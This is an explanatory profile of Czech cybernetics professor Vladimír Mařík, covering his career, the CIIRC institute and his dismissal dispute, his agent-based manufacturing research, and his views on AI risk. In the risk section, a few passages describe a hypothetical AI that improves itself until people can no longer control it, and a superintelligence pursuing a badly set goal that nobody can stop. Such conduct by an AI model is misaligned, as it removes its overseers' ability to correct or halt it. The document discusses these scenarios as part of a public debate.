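# Vladimír Mařík on AI and its risks in the Czech Republic

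## Who is Vladimír Mařík, and what did he build?

Vladimír Mařík (born 1952) is a Czech specialist in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Czech universities usually place research on artificial intelligence (AI) within cybernetics. Mařík has spent his academic career at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU, or ČVUT in Czech), where he set up a cybernetics department and later the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC). He has also explained AI to the Czech public for decades. He describes AI as a human tool and says people need not fear a hostile superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. He worries more about weapons, manipulation and machines with unlimited autonomy.

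Czech journalists had reasons to interview Mařík well before chatbots made AI a daily subject. Skoupá (2018), in *Proti odvolání průkopníka robotizace Maříka se postavila stovka zaměstnanců jeho institutu*, an article for the business daily Hospodářské noviny, wrote that Czechs regard him as the pioneer of the "fourth industrial revolution", the spread of robots through manufacturing. She added that scientists know him for his close ties with industry. He led the team that drafted the government's Industry 4.0 plan in 2016, and a year later the Czech president gave him the state Medal of Merit. Reporters who interview him are speaking to a professor, research manager and businessman who has a stake in how the country spends its money on AI.

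He graduated from CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering in 1975 and became professor of technical cybernetics in 1990, according to the official CV from TA ČR, the state agency that funds applied research. He took over the department of control engineering in 1997. Two years later he formed the Department of Cybernetics, which became an EU Centre of Excellence in 2000 and which he headed until 2013. While working at the university, he also founded the Prague research centre of Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory control equipment, and led it until 2009. TA ČR dates the centre's founding to 1993, while other biographies list him as its head from 1992. His research suited that kind of company because he specialised in agents, programs that each control one part of a system and negotiate with one another.

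In 1996 he also founded Certicon, a company that develops software and electronic circuits. By 2016 it had about 300 employees and sales of more than half a billion crowns, mostly to foreign multinationals, Skoupá reported. Pavel Ripka, as dean of the electrical engineering faculty, objected that he knew too little about the firm, which worked with the faculty on many projects. Mařík replied that he was open about it and had the legal side of the know-how in order.

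He directed CIIRC from 2013 to 2018 and has been its scientific director since. His entry in CTU's staff directory, *prof. Ing. Vladimír Mařík, DrSc., dr. h. c*, also lists him as director of RICAIP (an EU-backed centre for advanced industrial production), head of CIIRC's Department of Intelligent Systems and chairman of its science council. He was still scientific director in March 2026, when CIIRC (2026) announced his public lecture on brain activity and artificial consciousness.

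### The institute

Before CIIRC existed, more than twenty small teams worked on AI at CTU, according to Čabáková in *Vladimír Mařík in interview Hovory Tatiany Čabákové*, a 2025 Czech Radio interview. Mařík wanted an institute that was big enough for the rest of Europe to notice and that worked with industry. In Czech Leaders' *There is only good or bad research*, an interview from about the end of 2017, he named Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Tokyo universities as his models. He rejected the usual split between basic and applied research and said he deliberately mixed his teams so that people who prove theorems worked beside people who try out the results. He argued that the Czech Republic has no Siemens or IBM of its own and its small and medium-sized firms cannot afford research, so universities that depend on public money owe those firms their results.

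CIIRC's own chronology starts in February 2008, when Mařík took the idea for the institute to the prime minister, Mirek Topolánek. The state set aside CZK 600 million in 2009, but only CZK 104.5 million of it reached CTU, and a promise of CZK 300 million in 2010 led to nothing. CTU's academic senate, the elected body that shares power with the rector, approved the institute in April 2013, and it started work that July in temporary rooms. In September 2014 the government decided to pay for a building directly from the state budget.

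The CIIRC building opened in Prague's Dejvice district in May 2017. ČTK's *In Prague's Dejvice, the building of the CIIRC CTU institute* (2017) put the cost at about CZK 1.5 billion, of which the state paid one billion and CTU roughly 400 million. CTU's share angered part of the university. Six days before the opening, four critics presented a motion to remove the then rector, Petr Konvalinka, partly over this project. Kybic (2017), in *Návrh na odvolání rektora*, calculated that the university had invested CZK 425 million of its own money. It would get back about 203 million of that in tax, but he added at least 40 million in knock-on costs. Mařík has always defended the building. In CIIRC's *Interview with the Scientific Director prof. Vladimír Mařík* (2023), he said that the builders had needed no extra funding and that state auditors had found no defects. He also pointed out that the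 rector's office and part of the electrical engineering faculty use the building too.

About 140 employees were due to move in. At the end of 2017 Mařík counted 180 filled posts and expected 350 researchers within three years. In his slides *CIIRC CTU 10 Years Anniversary*, Mařík (2023) listed more than 250 researchers and 100 doctoral students, which meets the target only if the students are counted as researchers. By 2025 he was citing more than 300 researchers.

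The budget has been less steady. It was CZK 501 million in 2022 and, according to CIIRC (2026), about CZK 355 million in 2025. In his 2023 slides, Mařík protested that TA ČR had just dissolved the national competence centre for cybernetics and AI after what he called a non-transparent evaluation, and that the education ministry would fund no new research infrastructures for six years. He also warned that the ministry's delay of the next grant programme might kill some excellent teams. A late grant call hurt CIIRC because the state's regular institutional funding made up less than 3% of its 2022 budget.

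On the radio in 2025, he presented the same dependence as a strength, saying that CIIRC supports itself. Čabáková reported that it draws only 5% of CTU's budget. (This can't be compared with the 3%, which is a share of the institute's own money.) But he was "a bit sorry" about where the rest of the institute's funding came from. He said that large corporations that could buy research anywhere in the world buy it at CIIRC, while Czech money makes up a very small part. He also said that the institute does not serve Czech industry as much as its founders wished, which is a substantial admission given the case he had made for founding it.

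Čabáková says the institute draws little funding from CTU because big companies commission research from it. Grants appear to matter more. According to the institute's accounts, they supplied 72% of the 2025 budget, leaving at most 28% for industrial contracts and all other income.

CIIRC got the top rating on all criteria in the education ministry's five-year evaluation in 2025, and the evaluators called it a flagship of CTU. They also found that it could not yet name a technology that would make it known worldwide, and that its basic research lagged behind its applied work. In January 2026, the institute's managers conceded that their prototypes work in industry but few go into wide use.

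### Dismissal and return

On 4 June 2018 Vojtěch Petráček, who had been rector of CTU for four months, removed Mařík as director with immediate effect. Mařík was absent when Petráček announced the decision to the rector's advisory council, but colleagues called him and he arrived in time to hear some of the reasons.

Petráček, the rector, said in a statement reported in ICT Revue's *Vladimír Mařík odvolán z pozice ředitele institutu informatiky, robotiky a kybernetiky* that he and Mařík had been discussing a fair model of cooperation within the university since the previous autumn, but that Mařík kept returning to a picture of faculties and institutes at war. He also said that he had several times had to correct conduct by Mařík that went beyond what is acceptable from a subordinate. In Skoupá's summary, Mařík was not a team player and had spread untruths about threats to CIIRC.

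Mařík replied that the people who elected the rector, in a vote he called non-transparent, had long planned to get rid of him. He also blamed the law governing how rectors come to office. He had long complained about how universities are run. A few months earlier he had told Czech Leaders that senates with great powers and no responsibilities run Czech universities, and that such universities value publications and lessons taught over putting results into practice.

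Czech Television had just made things worse by showing *A člověk stvořil robota* ("And Man Created the Robot"), a documentary shot over a long period about the founding of CIIRC. In it, Mařík complains that the academic senate was so envious that it had not given the institute a single crown that year. When Hospodářské noviny asked, he conceded that CTU had paid millions towards its running, but said everything in the film had been true when it was filmed. Critics also noticed Certicon's name in the credits, and he replied that the firm had helped the new institute with free premises. Before the broadcast, Petráček had emailed Mařík, both asking and instructing him to stop it. The rector denied that the film was one of his reasons for the dismissal, but the email makes his denial hard to take at face value.

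More than half of CIIRC's 200 employees signed a protest, and two resigned. In an open letter, the institute's leaders (CIIRC, 2018) called the dismissal revenge on an opponent and complained that the rector had not quoted a single statement by Mařík. They answered the charge that Mařík set institutes against faculties by citing joint projects with the mechanical engineering faculty worth more than CZK 200 million. Burget (2018), in *Informace pro cleny CIIRC*, passed on a message from LEGO, which regarded Mařík as a kind of guarantor of the institute's quality and feared for its joint projects with CIIRC. Petráček (2018), in *Přijďte na členů CIIRC s rektorem ČVUT*, assured the staff that he stood firmly behind CIIRC and recalled that he had invited them to an informal talk some time before and only Mařík had come.

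CTU's supervisory board heard both men on 13 June. Its minutes, Správní rada ČVUT's *Zápis z mimořádného zasedání konaného dne 13. 6. 2018 v Praze* (2018), record that the rector, when asked, said he had never formally reproached Mařík over the substance of his work, only over his manner of communicating. Mařík had complained to the education minister in March that the rector was bullying him. The board found the dismissal unfounded and hasty and called on Petráček to revoke it, but declined to judge who was to blame for the quarrel. Much of its reasoning concerned damage, including experts leaving the country, nervous industrial partners, and the 2019 state budget, which the government was about to finalise.

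Others at CTU were less supportive. Michal Pěchouček, an AI researcher at the electrical engineering faculty, told Hospodářské noviny that it was untrue to portray CTU as a fossilised institution whose rector had sacked the head of its only modern workplace. Pěchouček is now rector himself, and spoke in that role to Czech public radio for Český rozhlas' *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI* (2026). The harshest critic was Jan Kybic, the senator who had attacked the building's costs in 2017. In a CTU forum thread that also includes posts by Matoušek and Hlaváč (2018), Kybic described Mařík as capable and successful but willing to use almost any means to reach his goals, including some that others find unethical. He added that Mařík settled disputes in court, harmed CTU's public image and had left CIIRC a burden on the university's finances. According to Kybic, most deans accepted the rector's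 right to dismiss Mařík, and a court did not uphold Mařík's challenge.

The prime minister, Andrej Babiš, then met CIIRC's staff and CTU's leadership on 4 October 2018 and favoured turning the institute into a separate research faculty. Petráček refused in an open letter, which ČVUT (2018) published. He wrote that all eight faculties opposed the idea, that nobody could lawfully found a faculty overnight, and that at least half a dozen other successful teams at CTU could ask for the same. Kybic took Babiš's remarks as plain pressure, including a hint that CTU might have to repay hundreds of millions of crowns that the state had lent it for a project with the engine maker GE Aviation. Babiš denied wanting to influence the decision.

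The two sides settled on 31 October. New statutes gave the institute more independence and, according to CIIRC, created the post of scientific director for Mařík. Ondřej Velek became director. Mařík did not get his old job back and CIIRC did not become a faculty, but the rector had to accept the man he had dismissed as one of the institute's leaders. Mařík and Velek were still running the institute together in January 2026.

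### The textbooks

Mařík was writing for students long before CIIRC existed. In 1987 he, Olga Štěpánková and a third author wrote 89 pages of teaching notes on AI for CTU's electrical engineering faculty. Štěpánková, Mařík and Lažanský's *Umělá inteligence (1)* (1993) began a series whose title means "Artificial Intelligence". Academia, the publishing house of the Academy of Sciences, published further volumes in 1997, 2001, 2003 and 2007. The sixth volume was Mařík, Štěpánková and Lažanský's *Umělá inteligence. (6)* (2013). The same three people led the series throughout, and specialists wrote many of the chapters.

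Ivan Havel (1998), in *Book Reviews*, judged the first two volumes a good textbook that covered most of the field in a fairly even style despite its 18 authors. He also listed misprints and a binding fault in his copy. *Umělá inteligence*, lecture notes from the Technical University of Liberec (TUL), lists all six volumes first in its reading list, ahead of the 2020 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard international textbook. This is only one university, but it was still recommending the series years after the last volume appeared.

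The early volumes teach AI as it was before learning from data became dominant, when programs searched through possible solutions, proved theorems, made plans, and reasoned with knowledge that people had written down. The first volume has 16 pages on machine learning and 25 on neural networks, together less than a fifth of its chapters. The longest chapter in the second, 63 pages co-written by Mařík, covers expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases. Together with the chapters on uncertainty and on extracting knowledge from experts, it fills more than a third of that volume. Mařík's own research appears in 36 pages on distributed AI, in which several programs solve a problem together. The shortest chapter, at 13 pages, is on natural language, the field from which today's chatbots come.

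The balance had shifted by the sixth volume, though less than one might expect. Several chapters cover ways to find patterns in data and to choose which features of the data matter. But the first five chapters, about 180 pages, are about ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them that let different programs share the same data. Mařík co-wrote the chapter on ontologies in manufacturing. The chapter on neural networks covers what they can compute in principle, and there is no separate chapter on deep learning, which had begun to win image-recognition contests a year earlier. Working through the volume in 2013 would have prepared a student much better for connecting the machines in a factory than for the next decade of AI.

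## What did his research on cooperating machines lead to?

Mařík researched how to connect the machines in a factory, both at CTU and at Rockwell's Prague centre. Most factories run on a hierarchy of programs. Planning software at the top determines what to make, scheduling software below it determines when, and at the bottom small industrial computers called controllers switch the motors and valves. Mařík's Rockwell colleagues Hall, Staron and Vrba wrote in *Holonic and Agent-Based Control* (2005) that these layers depend on one another so closely that engineers find them hard to change, that a central program reacts slowly, and that everything stops if it fails.

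*Intelligent agents take control*, a trade-magazine article by Shelley from the early 2000s, covers a workshop where Duncan McFarlane, a Cambridge engineer who worked with Mařík, said that a new machine can be as disruptive as a broken one. In either case, he said, programmers have to alter the planning, scheduling and ordering software. If they want a central program to cope with breakdowns by itself, they must also foresee every combination of failures. A plant with 20 parts that can each work or fail has more than a million states.

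Mařík and his colleagues gave each machine and each order its own program, called an agent, and let the agents divide the work among themselves. Such a system, which no single program controls, is called a multi-agent system.

### Bidding for work

The agents usually follow a procedure from 1980 called the contract-net protocol, which works like a call for tenders. *Applications of Semantics in Agent-Based Manufacturing Systems* (Obitko, Vrba and colleagues, 2010), which Mařík co-wrote, describes a version for a Cambridge laboratory where two robots packed razors, gel and deodorant into gift boxes. Each box has a product agent, which holds the list of steps for making the box. For each step, the product agent looks in a directory for workstations that can do the job and announces the task to them. Each workstation's agent replies with a bid based on its stock of materials, its capacity, how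 busy it is and how urgent the product is. The product agent takes the lowest bid, arranges transport with the shuttles' agents, and moves to the next step once the work is done.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a machine fails. An order needs 40 metal plates drilled within two hours, and each of three machines bids the number of minutes until it would finish. Machine A drills a plate a minute but is busy for another 10 minutes. B is free but takes two minutes per plate. C is as fast as A but is busy for an hour. A wins, but breaks down half an hour later with 20 plates done. The product agent then announces the remaining 20 plates as a new task. By then, B has accepted another job that will take it 20 more minutes.

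| Machine | First bid (40 plates) | Second bid (20 plates, half an hour later) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 40 = 50 minutes | broken down |
| B | 0 + 80 = 80 minutes | 20 + 40 = 60 minutes |
| C | 60 + 40 = 100 minutes | 30 + 20 = 50 minutes |

C made the worst bid at first, but now it wins. The plates are ready 80 minutes after the start, half an hour later than originally planned but well within the deadline. Nobody had to write a rule for what to do if A fails. But no program took the whole factory into account. If the next urgent order can only go to C, giving C the plates may have been a mistake, which a good central planner could have avoided.

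Engineers often call this approach holonic manufacturing. The word "holon" comes from the writer Arthur Koestler, who used it in 1967 for things that are both wholes and parts. In a factory, a holon is a unit of hardware and software that acts on its own and also belongs to a larger unit. For instance, a workstation bids for work as a single unit, and the robot, storage rack and docking station inside it divide the job among themselves in the same way.

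Rockwell built its holons in two layers. The lower layer is an ordinary control program in a language that factory technicians already know, and the negotiating agent runs on top of it. *Rockwell Automation's Holonic and Multiagent Control Systems Compendium* (Vrba, Tichý et al., 2011), an overview that Mařík co-wrote, presents this combination of new methods with "old-fashioned" controllers as the common feature of the company's work. The design was sensible because a valve that has to close within a fraction of a second can't wait for agents to finish negotiating.

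### Two Czech factories and a warship

Modelárna Liaz, a Czech workshop that makes dies and moulds for carmakers, was the first firm to use ExPlanTech, a planning system from Mařík's laboratory at CTU. *Expectations and Deployment of Agent Technology in Manufacturing and Defence* (Pěchouček, Rehák and Mařík, 2005) describes how the system worked there. Almost every job was a one-off, delivery times were short, and there were well over ten billion ways to divide up the work. Twenty agents represented the workshop's resources, including three computer-controlled milling machines, twelve designers, and a metal workshop with ten people.

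The best way to split a project depends on who is free, which in turn depends on how the project is split. ExPlanTech's planning agent therefore kept a rough estimate of how busy each resource would become if it got more work, and used it to propose a split. If an estimate was wrong, the resource's agent rejected the proposal and sent a counterproposal, and the planning agent corrected its estimate and tried again. Pěchouček and colleagues reported that the plan was close to the best possible after very few rounds, but they did not compare it with how the workshop had planned before. The system was in routine use by 2005, and the customer was satisfied enough to order an extension covering its suppliers. Certicon, Mařík's company, had helped to install the original system.

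The supplier project is the paper's best argument for agents. Suppliers don't want to show a customer all their plans and commitments, so nobody can collect the data in one place, and negotiation is the only way to plan. This part was still being tested in 2005.

At the carmaker Škoda Auto the case for agents was much weaker. The plant made thousands of engines a day and needed detailed plans for six weeks ahead that kept stocks low and production even. Linear programming, a standard mathematical method, took less than a second to calculate roughly how many engines to make each day. Agents for the production lines, stores and conveyor belts then set the order of each day's work. Pěchouček and colleagues conceded that a central program could have done all this well. They had used agents mainly because the customer asked for them and hoped to change the plant's layout later without much reprogramming.

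Rockwell's best-known agent system was for the US Navy, which wanted the chilled-water network on its ships to keep working after a missile strike. According to Hall and colleagues, the engineers needed three attempts. In the first, one agent knew the state of every valve and chose the route for the water, so a single hit could still disable the system. They then divided the calculation among several agents, but these exchanged so many messages that finding a route could take a very long time. Finally, they asked how little a valve needs to know to decide whether to open or close, and gave all valves the same few rules. This was simpler, and a bigger ship would only need more copies of the same agents.

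*An Intelligent Agent Validation Architecture for Distributed Manufacturing Organizations*, which Mařík wrote with Maturana, Staron and others, reports tests of this system from around 2004. The team connected 68 agents to a simulation of a destroyer's cooling network with two chilling plants and 16 users of cold water. When the team requested cooling for normal cruising, the agents could not find a route for the water. They also failed in the modes for battle and for port. One correction solved part of the problem, but further errors appeared, and the team kept debugging until everything ran as expected. Rockwell then demonstrated the system on the Navy's land-based test rig. Neither paper reports how much damage the finished system could survive, which was presumably the Navy's main question.

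### Why few factories bought it

Mařík told Shelley in the early 2000s that commercial customers were "considering" Rockwell's agents, but declined to give details. In 2005, Hall and colleagues wrote that relatively few had shown real interest. In 2010, Obitko and colleagues still reported very few real deployments.

*Recent Developments and Future Trends of Industrial Agents* (Leitão and Vrba, 2011) lists 16 manufacturing systems and classes seven as industrial, three as industrial prototypes and six as laboratory test beds. People around Mařík contributed to three of the seven industrial systems (Liaz, Škoda and a Rockwell project). The seven also include a system for making computer chips, though Leitão and Vrba describe it as running with a simulated factory. The one clear success among the rest was a DaimlerChrysler line for engine parts in Stuttgart, which agents ran for five years,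 until the product was discontinued. The agents reportedly raised productivity by 20%.

The main obstacle was that nobody could guarantee what the agents would do together. Engineers write rules for each agent, but Hall and colleagues knew of no formal method for deriving those rules from what a factory needs, or for predicting from the rules how the whole system would behave. Rockwell relied on simulation, and building the simulation took at least as much work as building the control system.

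Rockwell had met this problem in its first industrial project, a steel mill in Melbourne in the mid-1990s. The mill cooled its steel rods in a row of water boxes, and operators turned down orders if a box named in the recipe was broken, even when others could have replaced it. Rockwell let the boxes bid for the work. The agents did very well in every test, but Rockwell only let them recommend a set-up to the operator, because a mistake could hurt someone or damage the equipment. Giving them direct control would have meant testing every recipe with every possible set of boxes. So the flexibility that made the agents useful also made them too expensive to check. (Mařík's later views on how much autonomy machines should have belong to the next section, but he had seen this problem at close range.)

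Cost was another obstacle. Agents help only if they have options to choose between, so a factory needs spare machines or alternative routes, which cost far more than the software. Hall and colleagues suggested that this was why agents spread faster in information technology, where flexibility needs little new equipment. Manufacturers also expect a control system to last more than ten years and want several reliable suppliers. Few engineers had learned to design a system without central control.

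Researchers had made things worse by promising too much. According to Pěchouček and colleagues, companies bought agents because someone had offered them a "silver bullet". Many expected agents to solve problems too complex for any computer, or to learn whatever behaviour a customer wanted. Pěchouček and colleagues called the first expectation obviously incorrect and said people frequently overestimated the second. They asked their field to stop overselling and to concentrate on uses that justified the extra cost. They now advised careful analysis before using agents for planning and scheduling, which they had tried at Liaz and Škoda.

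Mařík co-wrote several surveys of agent technology in industry. In *Industrial adoption of agent-based technologies* (2005), he and McFarlane presented agents as an alternative to the centralised systems that prevailed in industry. *Industrial Applications of Agent Technologies* (2007), written with his textbook co-author Lažanský, covered the control of machines, the management of production and networks of cooperating firms, and argued that research on all three was converging. In *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies* (2008), Pěchouček and Mařík concluded that industry was strongly involved but had not used the full potential of agents. Mařík was fairly candid in these surveys, given that he also ran a company's research centre in the field.

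### Industry 4.0

In *Past, present, and future of industrial agent applications* (2013), Leitão, Mařík and Vrba were still making the case for agents, naming robustness, productivity and ease of expansion and rearrangement as their main benefits. Work on the Czech plan for Industry 4.0 began the next year. Industry 4.0, originally a German programme, means linking machines, products and planning software into networks that largely run themselves. This is close to what the agent researchers had wanted, but it doesn't require the machines to negotiate with each other. The idea is much easier to sell because a company can connect its machines to a central planning system and still call the result Industry 4.0.

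Mařík's team worked on the plan until 2016. In his 2023 interview with CIIRC, he said that the Czech concept had turned out broader than the German original because it included social impacts. It covered changes in transport, healthcare and society as a whole as well as industrial production, so he preferred to speak of "Society 4.0". Mařík, as lead author, was assessing his own document, but its wide scope did shape what he did next. At the end of 2017 he told Czech Leaders that he wanted CIIRC to host a national centre to help factories and support smart cities, smart regions and modern energy systems.

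He also told Czech Leaders how the new technology was supposed to reach smaller firms. Multinationals would supply it, CIIRC would learn to use it and show it working, and the smaller firms would come to the institute for advice. SAP, the German business software company, had installed its system at CIIRC so that researchers could connect production machines to it and students could practise on it. His Czech example was Linet, which makes hospital beds and had just sent its newest model for testing in an apartment full of sensors. Linet was getting help with its product, though, so the example offers little evidence of how Czech factories work.

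Factories have been slow to adopt the plan. In 2023, by his count eight years after it was first published, Mařík thought it would take at least ten more years before even "a part of the industry" could be said to work by its principles. At about the same time, the National Centre for Industry 4.0 at CIIRC reported that companies were collecting data but still couldn't use it to their advantage.

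Mařík has sometimes blamed the national character. In August 2018, two months after his dismissal as CIIRC's director, he gave an interview to the weekly Reflex, titled *Zničí nás roboti?* ("Will Robots Destroy Us?") (Bendová, 2018). He said many politicians understood what the country needed but ran into a Czech reluctance to change things or let anyone stand out. He warned that without an elite to lead it, the country would increasingly become an assembly shop for others. This may be part of the explanation, but Rockwell's customers in other countries had hesitated too, because of cost and risk, and a small Czech firm has more reason to worry about both than an American multinational.

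Mařík was still interested in cooperating machines in his 2023 interview. He expected the 2020s to bring robots that can work in teams, as well as more AI in factories and more humane contact between people and machines.

### Robots and jobs

When Bendová told Mařík that robots would reportedly replace 40% of jobs, he advised readers not to believe alarming reports that "robots will take people's work". He said people would do something else, or would share the remaining work and all have 40% more free time. He expected those who lost their jobs to retrain and move to work that still needed a human touch, such as services, hospitals, care for the old, education, culture and entertainment.

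He did not deny that machines replace labour, but he claimed that the people they replace would find other things to do. Earlier in the same interview, he had called intelligent production planning the real miracle of AI because it saves a great deal of human work without robots.

He cited the Czech labour market as evidence. He said companies were installing robots on quite a large scale because unions were pushing up the minimum wage, and he asked Bendová whether she saw any queues of unemployed workers. Czech unemployment was the lowest in the European Union in 2018 and still among the lowest in 2025, so robots had clearly not caused mass unemployment. But this was an easy test for his theory, because when workers are scarce, companies buy robots for jobs they cannot fill, and anyone a robot does replace soon finds another job. A low unemployment rate also doesn't show whether a former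 machine operator now earns less.

Shorter hours are the weaker part of his answer. If 40% of the work vanished and people shared the rest equally, a 40-hour week would shrink to 24 hours. Mařík did not say whether workers would still get a full week's pay, or who would make employers divide the work this way. An employer who needs 40% less labour can instead employ fewer people.

All of this was about robots in factories and the software that plans their work. In 2018 Mařík assumed that a machine would always be a "one-sided tool", good at only one thing, such as cooking dinner or taking notes at a conference. If so, a displaced worker can always move to something the machines can't do. Language models weaken that assumption, because the same model can write, translate, program and tutor. They also directly affect education, culture and entertainment, three of the fields where he expected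 people to find new work.

Care for the elderly looks safer because it requires physical work as well as conversation, but Mařík gave Bendová a reason to doubt this. He told her that at least half of Japanese robotics research was going into artificial pets to stand in for grandmothers' families and social robots meant to serve in some respects as a person's partner.

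## How dangerous does he think AI is?

Bendová began the Reflex interview of August 2018 by asking whether she would live to see AI match human intelligence. Mařík thought that neither of them would, and added "let's be glad". He quoted the Dalai Lama's remark that not getting what you want is sometimes an enormous piece of luck. He evidently expected trouble from a machine as clever as a person, and was reassured mainly because he thought it was far off.

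### Why he thought machines would not catch up

Mařík said that we speak of AI when we can't tell whether a reaction comes from a human or a machine. He used "real" AI to mean systems that work and react much as a person does, such as the programs that steer factory robots, self-driving cars and Mars rovers, or find cancer cells in an image. He dismissed a second kind, "mystical" or "divine" AI, as fantasy. He used those terms for the idea, which he connected with *The Matrix*, that some thought or substance in the universe will put abilities into machines.

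Few people who worry about superintelligence believe anything like that. *Opravdu se máme bát umělé inteligence?* ("Should We Really Be Afraid of AI?"), a sceptical 2023 essay by Černý and Wiedermann, gives a fairer account of what such people believe. Engineers first build a general AI that can do whatever human intelligence can. Somebody tells it to improve its own design, or it works out that a better design would help with another task, such as finding a cure for cancer. Each version then builds a cleverer one, until people can no longer follow or control the process. This may never happen, but there is nothing mystical about it, and it fits neither of Mařík's two categories. He also told Bendová that in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vision of superintelligence, machines gradually replace people and nobody knows which is which. But Bostrom's main worry is that a superintelligence would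 pursue a goal people had set badly and nobody could stop it.

Mařík saw a physical obstacle to real AI. Chip components can't shrink below the size of an atom, and he expected manufacturers to reach that limit in ten to fifteen years, after which processors would stop getting smaller or faster. But companies can still build larger machines by connecting more chips, or find methods that need less calculation, and they did both to build the large models of the following years. Intelligence also doesn't require such small parts, since brain cells are hundreds of times wider than a transistor.

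He put more weight on chips being lifeless. He said nobody properly understands how consciousness arises in a living person, and asked how anyone could then produce it in silicon. Two chips cannot create a third with a new mixture of traits, as two living beings can by combining their genes. He thought that consciousness reflects long-term changes in living matter, and that people inherit experiences and "archetypes" from their ancestors that a machine has no way to acquire. He was inclined to think that an artificial brain able to replace a human one in every respect would remain unrealistic for many more centuries.

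He also admitted that no experiment could yet confirm or refute Bendová's idea of an artificial brain becoming aware of itself. That is a good reason to be unsure, and so a poor basis for a forecast measured in centuries. Language models have since gained a kind of inheritance, because they learn from what earlier generations wrote. This doesn't make them conscious, but it has given them many human abilities.

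He also argued that a robot is always one-sided. However well someone programs it for one job, it will not be a complete being with real emotions. He said the same of brain implants. A chip might make Bendová a genius at crosswords, but her other abilities would suffer, and she would no longer be able to cook *svíčková* (beef in cream sauce) or lead an ordinary married life.

Most of his examples came from robots he had seen or heard about. A robotic seal in a museum in Tsukuba, Japan, snuggled up to anyone who stroked it or spoke to it. Mařík found this strange and even a little frightening, but the seal was only responding to a touch or a voice with programmed movements. At a big AI event in Prague, a robot woman was supposed to show how far the field had come, but the organisers ended up playing her voice from a tape recorder behind her. These examples illustrate showmanship better than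 they illustrate what AI could do, and Mařík himself said that the most effective systems are hardly visible.

### Kurzweil's dates

Bendová had read that an artificial brain should equal a human one in 2085. Mařík attributed the date to Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist. According to Mařík, Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that machines would match human intelligence in 2045, later moved the date to 2085, and in 2017 said it would probably not happen this century.

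Kurzweil's own statements contradict Mařík's account. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to reach human level by 2029 and the "singularity" to come in 2045, when machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of his day. He repeated both dates in 2017, the year when, according to Mařík, he gave up on the singularity happening this century, and again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil could still be wrong about the singularity, but Mařík's mistake matters because he gave the supposed retreat as a reason when he told Bendová not to worry.

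The two men also disagree about whether people should merge with machines. Kurzweil is certain that human brains will be connected to AI, according to *Osamostatní se AI nebo dojde k jejímu splynutí s lidskou inteligencí?* (Pehe, 2026), a review of the Czech edition of his latest work. Mařík approved of implants that restore patients to roughly the abilities of a healthy person, for instance by helping paralysed people walk. He called anything beyond that "playing with fire" and feared that some scientists would try it anyway.

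### The dangers he took seriously

Bendová remarked that if someone can program a seal to cuddle, someone can program a killer to kill. Mařík agreed that this frightened him. He said every general dreams of a system that finds and destroys the enemy on the battlefield by itself, and that the factory can simply replace if it doesn't come back. Such robot soldiers would have powerful weapons and would not be fully under human control. He said "we should stop" and decide how much autonomy to allow machines.

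He did not say where the limit should be. Rockwell's engineers had set one at the Melbourne steel mill, where the agents recommended a set-up and a human operator decided. A similar rule for weapons would require a person to approve every target, but an army that keeps the rule will react more slowly than an enemy that ignores it.

Mařík said he had asked himself whether humanity would really stop. He thought some people would always refuse because they saw a chance to make money, but he believed the danger was so great that it would force humanity to stop. The ban on using chemical weapons in war gives his view some support, since governments agreed to it after seeing what gas had done in the First World War. But they acted after the damage had been done, and a shared fear of the danger won't necessarily make governments stop, because each may fear its rivals more than the weapon.

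In *Moderní technologie se stále více vymykají kontrole*, published in November 2026, the Czech political commentator Pehe (2026) took the opposite view of how people react to danger. He wrote that the world had ignored experts' warnings about hasty AI development, that politicians were now playing down predictions that AI could destroy civilisation, and that the leaders of the great powers put winning the technological race first. His article is an opinion piece, but eight years after the interview, Mařík's prediction has not come true.

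Mařík was more pessimistic about manipulation than his reputation suggests. When Bendová asked whether someone with enough money for robots and chips could dominate everyone else, he replied that she was not fantasising all that much. He said people could already use clever algorithms on the internet to gain money or influence at others' expense. His examples ranged from the "completely legitimate" software of the Czech billionaire Janeček, through fake news on Facebook, to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He said the aim was mostly money, but sometimes it was power and changing how people think to suit someone's political or military interests. When she asked whether we might lose our free society because of AI, he said that we might, and that this was already happening.

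He stayed off Facebook because he felt it steered its users, and he wanted to keep his privacy. He was happy to have a car that stopped him from crashing, but not one that bullied him.

His worry about isolation came largely from Japan. He described young people who see the world through a tablet and text their parents to say what they want for dinner. A well-known Japanese professor of robotics envied Mařík his grandchildren, because the professor's own three children, all in their thirties, sat at home at their computers and would not go on dates. A Japanese princess asked Mařík whether lonely people could replace a partner with a robot. He told her that a nation of single people living with robots did not seem to him a very happy solution, though he conceded to Bendová that a robot might be enough for some people. Jiří Matas, another CTU cyberneticist, similarly suggests in a podcast that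 the University of West Bohemia lists that the biggest risk of AI is a world so comfortable that we won't want to leave it.

### After ChatGPT

Four years after the interview, ChatGPT was released to the public and could hold a conversation on almost anything. Mařík, Trčka and Černý then edited *Proč se nebát umělé inteligence?* ("Why Not to Fear AI?"), a collection of essays more than 400 pages long. CIIRC launched it on 11 November 2024. Vojtěch Petráček, the rector who had dismissed Mařík six years earlier, was the guest of honour and "christened" the book, as is the Czech custom.

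According to CIIRC CTU's *Why not to worry about artificial intelligence?*, its intended readers were people whom bad popularisation had made afraid of AI. The institute promised them a sober view, free of myths, exaggerated expectations and "artificially induced fears". The contents are less reassuring than the title, with chapters by Tomáš Mikolov, a Czech pioneer of language models, on opportunities and threats, by Pěchouček and Petr Somol on security, and by others on deepfakes, AI in China and the labour market.

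Only the last part, "So why not be afraid?", directly addresses the book's title. It opens with 20 pages by Černý on the unknown territory between present-day AI and a hostile superintelligence. Other chapters cover carer robots and how AI might make people morally better. Mařík wrote the final chapter, 14 pages on AI and consciousness. He presumably still thought in 2024 that consciousness was central to whether people should fear AI, since he could have ended the book with his chapter on factories instead. Two weeks later, CIIRC held a conference on consciousness and a workshop on AI and ethics.

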